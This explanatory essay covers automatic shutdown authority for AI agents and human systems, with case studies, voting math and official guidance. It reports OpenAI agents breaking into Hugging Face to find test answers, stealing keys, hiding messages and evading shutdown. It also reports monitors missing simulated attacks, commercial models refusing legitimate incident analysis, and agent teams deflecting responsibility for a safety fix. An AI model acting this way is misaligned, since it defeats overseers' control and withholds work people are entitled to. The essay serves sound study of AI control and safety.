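Security software can cut a computer off from its network in seconds, and one command can usually reconnect it. A needless shutdown therefore does much less harm than one on a power grid, so letting an AI agent act alone is easiest to justify on computer networks. But the command to reconnect also has to travel over a network, and some shutdowns have lasted for hours because they cut off the people who could have reversed them.

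### From one session to a whole network

The table lists the main ways to contain an intruder or a fault, from narrowest to widest. The times are typical and vary between products.

| Action | Time to take effect | Who loses access | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Seconds, or up to an hour or so if the service can't cancel a login token early | One user or program, in one service | The user logs in again |
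| Disable an account | Seconds to minutes | One person, or every program that uses the account | An administrator re-enables it |
| Isolate a machine | Seconds to minutes, if the machine is online | Its user and everyone who relies on it | A command from the security console, which the machine can still reach |
| Block a network segment | Seconds | Everyone in the segment, sometimes including the security team | Someone removes the firewall rule |
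| Withdraw a route | Seconds to minutes | Everyone outside who needs the addresses behind it | Operators announce the route again, if they can still reach the routers |

A route is an announcement from one network to others that it can deliver traffic to certain addresses. Networks exchange these announcements through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). When a network withdraws a route, the rest of the internet stops sending traffic to those addresses.

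The type of action is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. Isolating an office worker's laptop needlessly might cost $100 in lost work. If isolating it during a real intrusion would avert $100,000 of harm, the trip threshold is about 0.1%, so an agent should act on very weak evidence. Isolating the server that holds a hospital's patient records uses the same command, but it might cost $1 million if needless and avert $4 million if justified. The threshold is then 20%. An agent therefore needs to know what each machine does, but many organisations don't have a complete list of their machines.

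### How Facebook disconnected itself

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about five and a half hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

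An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, sit in smaller facilities around the world. A name server that can't reach the data centres withdraws its own routes, because its connection is usually at fault, and users' requests go to another name server. This time all the name servers lost contact at once and withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

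The rule makes sense for a single server, but nothing checked how many other servers were applying it at the same time. Virginia's data centres had the same problem in 2024.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Celso Martinho and Tom Strickx, describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare's own large network. Facebook's routing changes peaked at about 15:40 UTC. Its domain name stopped working at about 15:50 and came back at 21:20. Apps and users kept retrying in the meantime, so the servers that look up domain names for the public had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's servers coped, but a smaller operator's might not have.

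With the backbone down, most of Facebook would have been unusable even without the route withdrawal. But the withdrawal made the fault harder to fix, because many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages needed the name servers. The separate emergency network was also down. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

They also couldn't switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Facebook had practised restarting whole regions in drills, which helped, though it had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

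### A floor under automatic removal

Engineers had already solved a version of this problem in load balancers, which share incoming requests among many servers. A load balancer checks each server's health and stops sending requests to those that fail. Many also have a floor that prevents the check from removing too many servers. In Envoy, a widely used open-source program, this is called the *panic threshold*. By default, if fewer than 50% of the servers pass the check, Envoy ignores the results and sends requests to all of them.

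A floor on the number of servers kept in service is useful because, when most servers seem to fail at once, the check itself may be wrong. Even if the check is right, removing servers increases the load on the rest. For example, if 1,000 requests arrive each second at ten servers that can each handle 150, removing four servers would overload the other six.

| Servers failing the check | Requests per server with no floor | Requests per server with a 50% floor |
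|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 143 | 143 |
| 4 | 167 (overloaded) | 167 (overloaded) |
| 6 | 250 (overloaded) | 100, spread over all ten |

When six of the ten servers fail the check, the floor keeps requests going to all ten. If the check was wrong, all 1,000 requests succeed. If it was right, the four working servers answer 400 requests and the other 600 fail. Without the floor, those four servers would receive all 1,000 requests and could answer at most 600. They might answer fewer, because overloaded servers often slow down until they fail too.

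The 50% default is too low for this system. It needs at least seven servers to carry the load, so the floor should be 70%. Whoever sets the floor needs to know how much spare capacity the system has and update the floor when traffic grows.

A percentage floor requires something that can count the servers, which is difficult when they have lost contact with each other. In a message to a network operators' mailing list the day after Facebook's outage, Slabbert (*Better description of what happened*, 2021) suggested a method that needs no counting. A name server that fails its check would keep announcing its route but mark it as less preferred. Traffic would go to the servers that pass. If all of them fail, no better route exists, so traffic would still go to them.

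The drawback is that the servers may give out old addresses, but Slabbert thought it "better to serve stale data than none at all". At Facebook, the addresses would have led to data centres that nobody could reach, but some of the engineers' tools might have kept working, which could have shortened the outage.

Software that removes suspected malware also needs a limit. After an update in April 2010, McAfee's antivirus program misidentified a normal Windows XP file as a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Every machine had the same file, so the false alarms came at once. A limit on how many machines the program could act on in an hour would have contained the damage.

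But an agent that isolates machines can't just copy the panic threshold. A load balancer that ignores a correct health check lets some requests fail, while a security agent that ignores a correct alarm leaves an intruder in the network. If ransomware has reached 60% of a company's computers, an agent that may isolate only 10% of them is nearly useless. An agent at its limit would do better to keep the existing isolations in place and ask a person before adding more. Attackers might then plant false alarms to use up the limit, so the person would have to answer quickly.

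### Colonial Pipeline

People can also shut down more than they need to. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee the next month that a control-room supervisor had ordered a halt to keep the malware out of the *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10.

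Colonial didn't restart the pipeline until 12 May. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the operational technology. The attackers had stolen data, locked business computers and collected a ransom worth about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the US government later recovered. The shutdown therefore almost certainly harmed the public far more than the intrusion did directly.

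The supervisor's decision to shut down the pipeline may still have been right. At 5:55, Colonial knew that someone had broken into its business network, but not how they had got in or how far they had gone. Malware in the control system could have caused a spill or an explosion. Suppose a shutdown would have averted $1 billion of harm if such malware was present, and that six hours without the pipeline would cost $5 million, since fuel terminals keep some stock. The trip threshold is then about a 0.5% chance of malware in the control system, and a ransom note probably justifies that much suspicion.

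The cost of a shutdown rises as the terminals run out of fuel. If a five-day stop costs $500 million, its threshold is 33%, and by then investigators have had days to look for signs of the attackers in the control system. Given what Colonial knew at the time, the shutdown is easy to defend for the first few hours but much harder to defend by the fifth day. Continuing a shutdown is a separate decision from starting one and requires new evidence.

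Colonial also had trouble restarting. In 2022, the federal pipeline regulator alleged that the company had not planned properly for running and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had worsened the fuel shortages. Colonial's motive for the shutdown is in some dispute. CNN reported during the shutdown that the company had worried about being unable to bill its customers. If so, Colonial stopped the pipeline partly to avoid losing money, while drivers bore most of the harm.

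A narrower action would have been to cut the links between the business network and the operational technology and keep the fuel flowing. That works only if the pipeline can run safely without data from the business side, and a company has to find that out before an attack. An agent could have helped by searching the logs for traffic between the two networks, which might have shown within hours whether the pipeline needed that data, but it couldn't have made up for the lack of a plan to run the pipeline by hand.

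### What AI did in the Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a test. According to Hugging Face, AI detected and analysed the intrusion, and people cut it off.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorted the company's security alerts and that linking several of them exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced alerts, but nothing connected them or raised their priority during the attack. The two accounts don't fully agree, most likely because the AI connected the alerts late.

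Hugging Face was slow to contain the agents that broke into its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze reports that the agents had full control of several internal clusters (groups of servers that software manages together) by 22:43 that day. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, about 58 hours after the first leak, when the security team had already cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

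The narrow actions in the table would have struggled against this intruder:

- Ending sessions would not have been enough, because the agents had stolen a key that let them create valid login tokens of their own.
- Isolating one machine would have left the others, since the agents had installed software on eleven servers that restarted itself when someone removed it.
- Blocking the addresses that the agents used for communication would have blocked ordinary users too, because the agents passed messages through public websites and Hugging Face's own public datasets.

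The evidence was also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. A defending agent that waited for visible damage would have missed the attack, but one that isolated a machine after every suspicious failure might have shut down much of the company. The intruders had disguised their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so software that cancelled only those would have left the rest usable.

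AI was most useful after the attack. Hugging Face's analysis agents reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They also identified the credentials the intruders had accessed, so staff knew which ones to cancel and replace. Staff also rebuilt the compromised servers.

Hugging Face first tried using commercial models over the internet for this work, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. An agent with authority to isolate machines could fail in the same way, by refusing to examine the evidence when someone needs a decision. Tests on harmless data would not reveal this kind of missed trip.

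### Automatic shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI had trouble stopping its own agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July didn't know how much it mattered. On 5 July, they repaired and rebuilt a software storage service after an outage, which happened to erase the agents' message board. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had built another one.

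An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Over the next few hours, staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, they believed they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. Even an owner with full authority to stop a system may not know everything that is running.

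OpenAI has since moved towards automatic shutdown in stages. Under the rules it announced in August, AI monitors read the models' written reasoning and page staff about severe problems. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also building software to end a test if paged staff didn't respond, which matches the "acts unless vetoed" level of authority. It says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

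By November, the monitors could act directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that a monitor can raise an alert or pause a job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers that run the model reject the job's next request. The halt is not immediate because those servers briefly store earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

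The intruders in the July attack took 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, a 30-minute review would have allowed about 160 more actions, and a 35-second delay about three. The intruders took more than six hours to go from running their first command on a Hugging Face server to controlling whole clusters, so people would have had time to review the attack if someone had alerted them, but a faster attacker might not leave enough time.

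OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident unfolded, and the monitors may not catch a different one as early.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. Facebook's name servers followed much the same principle. This design is easier to defend at OpenAI because the jobs are research, which can wait, and customers' requests run on a separate system. If an agent protected a hospital's network this way, its failure would cause an emergency.

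Safeguards on customer-facing services can still interact badly. OpenAI described an outage of about 30 minutes in which several models became slow or returned errors. A protective circuit breaker had earlier paused part of the software that assigns computers to models, and the pause interacted with other automated systems.

### Missed intrusions and false isolations

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its AI monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI model. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, and the test appeared in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown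 weaknesses.

False isolations have received much less attention. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the number of harmless events its AI triage flagged, and OpenAI's August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the monitors OpenAI wants to trust with automatic shutdown. Security software vendors advertise accuracy figures, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited tests aren't enough. The agency, which advises the Australian government on computer security, tells buyers to ask for evidence from real operations, including false-alarm rates, and to test the tools on their own networks.

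The advice is to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and to have a person approve any action that is "high impact or state-changing". Isolating a laptop is reversible but changes the laptop's state, so the advice is unclear on this common case. After the July incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that people should approve high-impact actions, and recommended joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

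A single false-isolation rate wouldn't be enough to decide whether an agent may isolate machines automatically, because some machines cost far more to cut off than others. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates 1 healthy machine in 10,000 each day. In a company with 20,000 laptops, that is two a day, or 730 a year. At $100 each, these mistakes cost $73,000 a year, which may be a good price for stopping one serious intrusion. Across 500 critical servers, the same rate gives about 18 wrong isolations a year, which cost $18 million at $1 million each. Measurements would be more useful if they separated laptops from critical servers and included how long each machine stayed cut off.

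## Requiring independent confirmation before a shutdown

To reduce wrong isolations of critical servers, a company can require a second agent to agree before the first one acts. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, they would rarely flag the same healthy server on the same day, and wrong isolations across the 500 servers in the last example would fall from about 18 a year to about one every 550 years. Real agents won't do nearly that well, because they tend to make the same mistakes and one false message can mislead both.

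### How many votes to require

Adding agents without requiring them to agree makes needless shutdowns more common. If ten agents can each stop a system alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so needlessly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

Now suppose there are three agents and any two must agree, an arrangement that engineers call two-out-of-three voting. If each agent is wrong with probability *q*, each of the three possible pairs is wrong together with probability *q*². Adding these up counts the case where all three are wrong three times instead of once, so the chance of a needless trip is

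3*q*² − 2*q*³

At *q* = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The same formula applies to missed trips. If each agent misses a real emergency with probability *m*, the probability that at least two miss it and the vote fails is 3*m*² − 2*m*³. The table compares five arrangements when *q* is 1% and *m* is 5%, assuming the agents' mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can trip the system | Needless trip | Missed trip |
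|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| Both of two together | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any of ten | 9.6% | Almost never |

Only two-out-of-three voting makes both missed emergencies and needless shutdowns much rarer than with one agent. *2oo3 Voting Architecture*, an explanation on an instrumentation forum, notes that this voting method misses three times as many emergencies as letting either of two devices trigger a shutdown, and causes three times as many needless shutdowns as requiring both to agree. Industrial plants still often choose it when they need high safety but can't tolerate frequent needless shutdowns.

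Two-out-of-three voting also performs well when nobody knows how common emergencies are. The earlier costs were $50 million for a needless shutdown and $1 billion for a missed one. If 1 in every 10,000 decisions involves a real emergency, requiring both of two agents to agree and requiring two of three each cost roughly $15,000 per decision on average. If emergencies are ten times as common, the average rises to about $102,000 when both must agree but only $22,000 with two-out-of-three voting.

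Needless trips can make a plant less safe as well as less productive. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that operators lose trust in a device that often trips needlessly and may bypass it, and that every restart gives people another chance to err. Its example is a safety system with three pressure sensors, two of which must detect high pressure, and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The design requires agreement only to detect the emergency, not to stop the flow. The same division would suit a grid, where two agents might have to agree that a line should open, while either of two breakers could open it.

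Voting helps only if each agent is right more often than not. If each one independently misses an unfamiliar emergency 60% of the time, a two-out-of-three vote misses it about 65% of the time. A vote could therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar emergencies, which are the main reason for wanting agents at all.

### The most alarmed agent decides

When any one agent can trigger a shutdown alone, the most alarmed agent decides whether it happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises even if every agent wants only the common good and none is biased towards acting.

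In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose a shutdown has a true value of −1, meaning it would do harm, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would think the shutdown worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent thinks so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Averaging the ten estimates would be more accurate, but if any one agent can trigger the shutdown, the highest estimate determines whether it happens.

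Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. If they can't communicate, each can correct for the curse by asking how good the action would be if everyone else thought it a bad idea, because its decision only makes a difference in that case. In their example, an agent acting alone should act whenever it estimates a value above 0, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let a law, a designated member or a majority vote decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". With five agents in the model, a majority vote did almost as well as someone who knew the true value.

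These remedies should be easier to apply to AI agents than to people, because a developer can build in a higher threshold or a vote. But that requires somebody with authority over all the agents. If fifty companies each run a data centre with an agent that can disconnect it from the grid, nobody may know how many such agents there are. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether people who would bear the consequences should have a vote, even if they couldn't carry out the action themselves. Without one, three agents working for a utility could vote unanimously to black out a town whose residents had no say.

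The same problem affects vetoes in reverse. If five people can each cancel an announced shutdown, and each wrongly cancels 10% of the justified ones, about 41% of justified shutdowns won't happen. Letting more people veto a shutdown therefore prevents more needless shutdowns but also blocks more justified ones.

### When the lone agent is right

A person who acts alone sometimes has the best judgment. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against the argument for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that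 people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures already made people too deferential, the unilateralist's curse could have helped by offsetting those pressures.

Historical cases are limited evidence about shutdowns, but the objection to requiring confirmation is serious because agents may have different information. Suppose three agents monitor a substation, and only one receives the temperature of a transformer's oil. If the transformer overheats while the voltage and current look normal, the other two will vote against a trip. Their votes will count as disagreement even though they simply lack the temperature reading. It would be better to let them abstain, or to send them the temperature and ask them to vote again.

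When agents share evidence, a confident agent with a faulty reading can persuade the others. Recording each agent's first vote before it sees the others' reasoning would at least let operators check whether the agents reached the same conclusion independently.

Voting can also be too slow. If three agents would decide after 3, 20 and 40 seconds, a system that requires two of them to agree shuts down after 20. In Spain in April 2025, a 20-second delay would have left four seconds before the last alternating-current link opened.

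### Mistakes that voters share

The voting formulas assume that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same small pipe. If solids block it, neither sensor detects a rise in pressure. Facebook's name servers had a similar weakness in 2021, when the loss of one backbone made every server's health check fail.

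Engineers usually allow for this with the *beta-factor model*, which Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a device's failures into a share β that affects all the devices at once and a share 1 − β that affects only one. Voting reduces the second share but leaves the first as it was. For two-out-of-three voting, Ye gives the rate of needless trips as

6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

where λ is the rate at which one sensor gives a false trip signal and *T* is the average time it takes to repair it. Suppose each sensor does so once in ten years, repairs take a day, and β is 5%. The first term gives one needless trip in about 6,700 years and the second gives one in 200 years, so the shared cause accounts for 97% of needless trips. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help.

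IEC 61508, an international safety standard, uses values of β, the share of failures with a common cause, between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that connects them. Engineers choose a value with a checklist, but Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its questions are ambiguous and its scores seem arbitrary. Devices can fail together because they share software, maintenance staff, procedures or a location. AI agents could also share a base model, training data, instructions or a data feed. If each agent wrongly called for a shutdown 1% of the time and half of those errors had a shared cause, a two-out-of-three vote would still trigger a needless shutdown 0.5% of the time, 17 times as often as if the errors were independent.

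Nobody seems to have measured β for agents that make shutdown decisions, but several studies have measured how often language models are wrong about the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, while unrelated mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case in a thousand. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ* carry as much information as

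*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With *φ* = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and three would be worth about 1.7. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about language.

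In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On one mathematics test, all the models failed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from how often each pair failed together. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but it suggests that checking agents in pairs can understate the risk that they all fail together.

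Other studies examine which wrong answer models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% for matching wrong answers, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A shutdown decision has only one wrong answer in each case, so how often wrong answers match matters less than whether agents fail in the same cases.

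Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for that. If two agents have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one test, the correlation between two models' errors (*ρ*) averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two agents that each err 1% of the time had these correlations, they would both be wrong 0.37% or 0.27% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Requiring a second agent to confirm would then prevent about 63% to 73% of needless shutdowns, which is useful but far below the 99% that independent errors would give.

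Choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. But those models made many more errors than an agent with shutdown authority should. When error rates are high, many shared errors are coincidences, so improving accuracy helps more than mixing families. At a 1% error rate, nearly all shared errors come from correlation between the models' errors, so mixing families should matter more if it lowers that correlation for rare errors.

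Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, an operator could ask two agents whether a line is overloaded and, separately, whether it is within its limit. An agent that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both agents do this, they share an error. In the models' written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. In the rest, the models' answers were consistent, so this method could not distinguish them from correct agreement.

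### When each agent leaves it to another

A group can fail to respond to an emergency even though any member could have acted, as on the Somerville escalator. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it also occurs in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. One agent managed the project and divided the programming among the other eight.

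In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No software could do both, since treating 27 of the 100 test patients brings the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

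In a second task, the software recommended news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and keeping out misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points better the single agent did on safety, over about 30 runs of each kind.

| Model | More sepsis cases caught | More misinformation kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
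| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of these models and had both the largest and the smallest gap. So a test of one agent, or of a team on a different task, is a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

The teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents said that another agent should fix it, and others argued that it didn't need fixing. Across all five models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for only 16% on the news task, which could be chance. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours but didn't assign them at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

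Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. This combination was also the most reliable on the news task, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

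These teams were building a detector, not deciding whether to stop a live system, so their numbers don't transfer directly, but the lesson about responsibility probably does. If eight agents each monitor one region of a grid, each might treat a voltage problem that crosses regions as another agent's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for the whole grid would address this, and that agent needn't have authority to trip the grid alone. It could be required to look for such problems and call a vote, and other agents would have to confirm the trip.

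### Forged alarms

A false message can also be a common cause. On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. According to KQED, the post appeared at 1:07 p.m. and major US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. Reuters estimated that the drop briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500. Associated Press (2013) reported that the agency announced at 1:12 that the post was false, and that prices had roughly recovered by about 1:13.

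The hoax came nowhere near triggering the market-wide circuit breaker, which requires a 7% fall. An agent that read the news could have halted trading at 1:08, and a 15-minute halt would have lasted longer than the scare. Three agents that all read the post might have voted unanimously to halt, and reposts would have looked like confirmation. But DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, so an agent that checked the wire would have had good reason to doubt the post.

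Polish railways use a radio signal that stops trains remotely in an emergency. In August 2023, unauthorized people repeatedly sent this signal, and nearly 100 trains stopped or ran late over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men that Sunday, one of them a serving police officer, whom the force then suspended. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

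The problem had occurred before. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* lists unauthorised stop signals from 2020 to 2023 among the reasons for an investigation by the country's Supreme Audit Office. The rail operator said that passengers had not been in danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. A stopped train is usually safe, so it is reasonable to let a single signal stop one. The weakness was that unauthorised people could also send a working signal.

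Requiring a second signal would be a poor remedy because waiting for it would delay the stop, and a train travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds. Checking the sender's identity electronically could take much less time, but it would not have exposed the false news post, which came from the agency's real account. Checking identity stops a stranger from raising an alarm, but not someone who has taken over a trusted account or an authorised person who is wrong.

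### What a separate measurement adds

A protective relay's only inputs are electrical measurements, so to deceive it, someone would have to change the current or voltage, or tamper with the instruments, wiring or settings. An agent that also reads messages, logs and news reports can detect emergencies that a relay can't, but anyone who can get text in front of it can try to deceive it, for example with a false report or an instruction disguised as a report. Adding more agents that read the same text gives little protection.

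A physically separate measurement can help a great deal in confirming an emergency. Suppose a real emergency is under way in 1 of every 10,000 hours. Written reports of an emergency appear in 90% of those hours and, through error or forgery, in 0.5% of normal hours. A report then raises the probability of an emergency from 0.01% to about 1.8%. Suppose a temperature sensor reads high in 95% of emergencies and 1% of normal hours. If the sensor also reads high, the probability rises to about 63%. A second report copied from the first would leave the probability at about 1.8%, below the 4.8% trip threshold in the earlier example.

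The sensor adds this much only if whatever produced the false report can't also affect the reading. It should therefore have its own wiring and power supply, and its reading should reach the breaker without passing through the network that carries the messages. It also has to measure the reported danger itself. A normal temperature is good evidence against a report of an overheating transformer, but not against a report of a planned attack. Financial markets often have no physical quantity to measure, so the best substitute may be a second source that gets its information separately.

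Requiring confirmation also gives an intruder a new way to prevent a justified shutdown. If two sensors must agree, the intruder only has to disable one, whereas two-out-of-three voting requires disabling two. Designers must also decide how to count a failed sensor. Ye notes that some safety systems trip when they detect such a failure, which reduces missed trips but causes more needless ones. An intruder who cuts the cables to two of three sensors can stop the system if a lost sensor counts as a vote to trip, or keep it running during an emergency if it counts as a vote against. When sensors are lost this way, trains should probably stop, but a power grid should probably keep running as long as its local relays still work.

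## Setting the limits of an agent's shutdown authority

Even agents that check one another will sometimes order a needless shutdown, so whoever gives an agent authority has to decide how much harm one mistake may do. *Operating limits* are the written bounds on what an agent may stop, how much of it, for how long and on what evidence. For physical equipment, though, most official advice is that an agent shouldn't act without a person's approval.

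### Whether an agent may act alone

The strictest advice is in the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies, from seven countries, advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Their main reason is reliability, since a model can give operators plausible but false information when they most need the truth. Operators may also be unable to work out why the model acted, and they may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

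The advice uses "safety" to mean physical safety, so it covers opening a breaker on a power line but not isolating an office laptop. It also does not exclude all machine learning. CISA lists small pre-trained models in local controllers among current uses, for example to keep equipment in a known safe state. The document is a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then, but even a very accurate agent can raise mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare.

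In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published more general advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. Under this advice, designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This is a good rule, because an agent that could classify a shutdown it triggers as low-impact would have no real limit on its authority.

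The Five Eyes agencies also worry that anyone who manipulates an agent can use its permissions. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs security patches receives a request to install one and "clean up" the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow it to. A better model might refuse, but an attacker who found another way to manipulate it could use the same permissions.

In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) make the case for letting an agent act without approval. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. Breeden similarly doubts that a person can approve everything a financial agent does. Yazdinejad and colleagues would have people set the agent's permitted actions, the equipment it may not touch, its time limits and its fallback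 in advance, and would hold designers and operators accountable for those choices.

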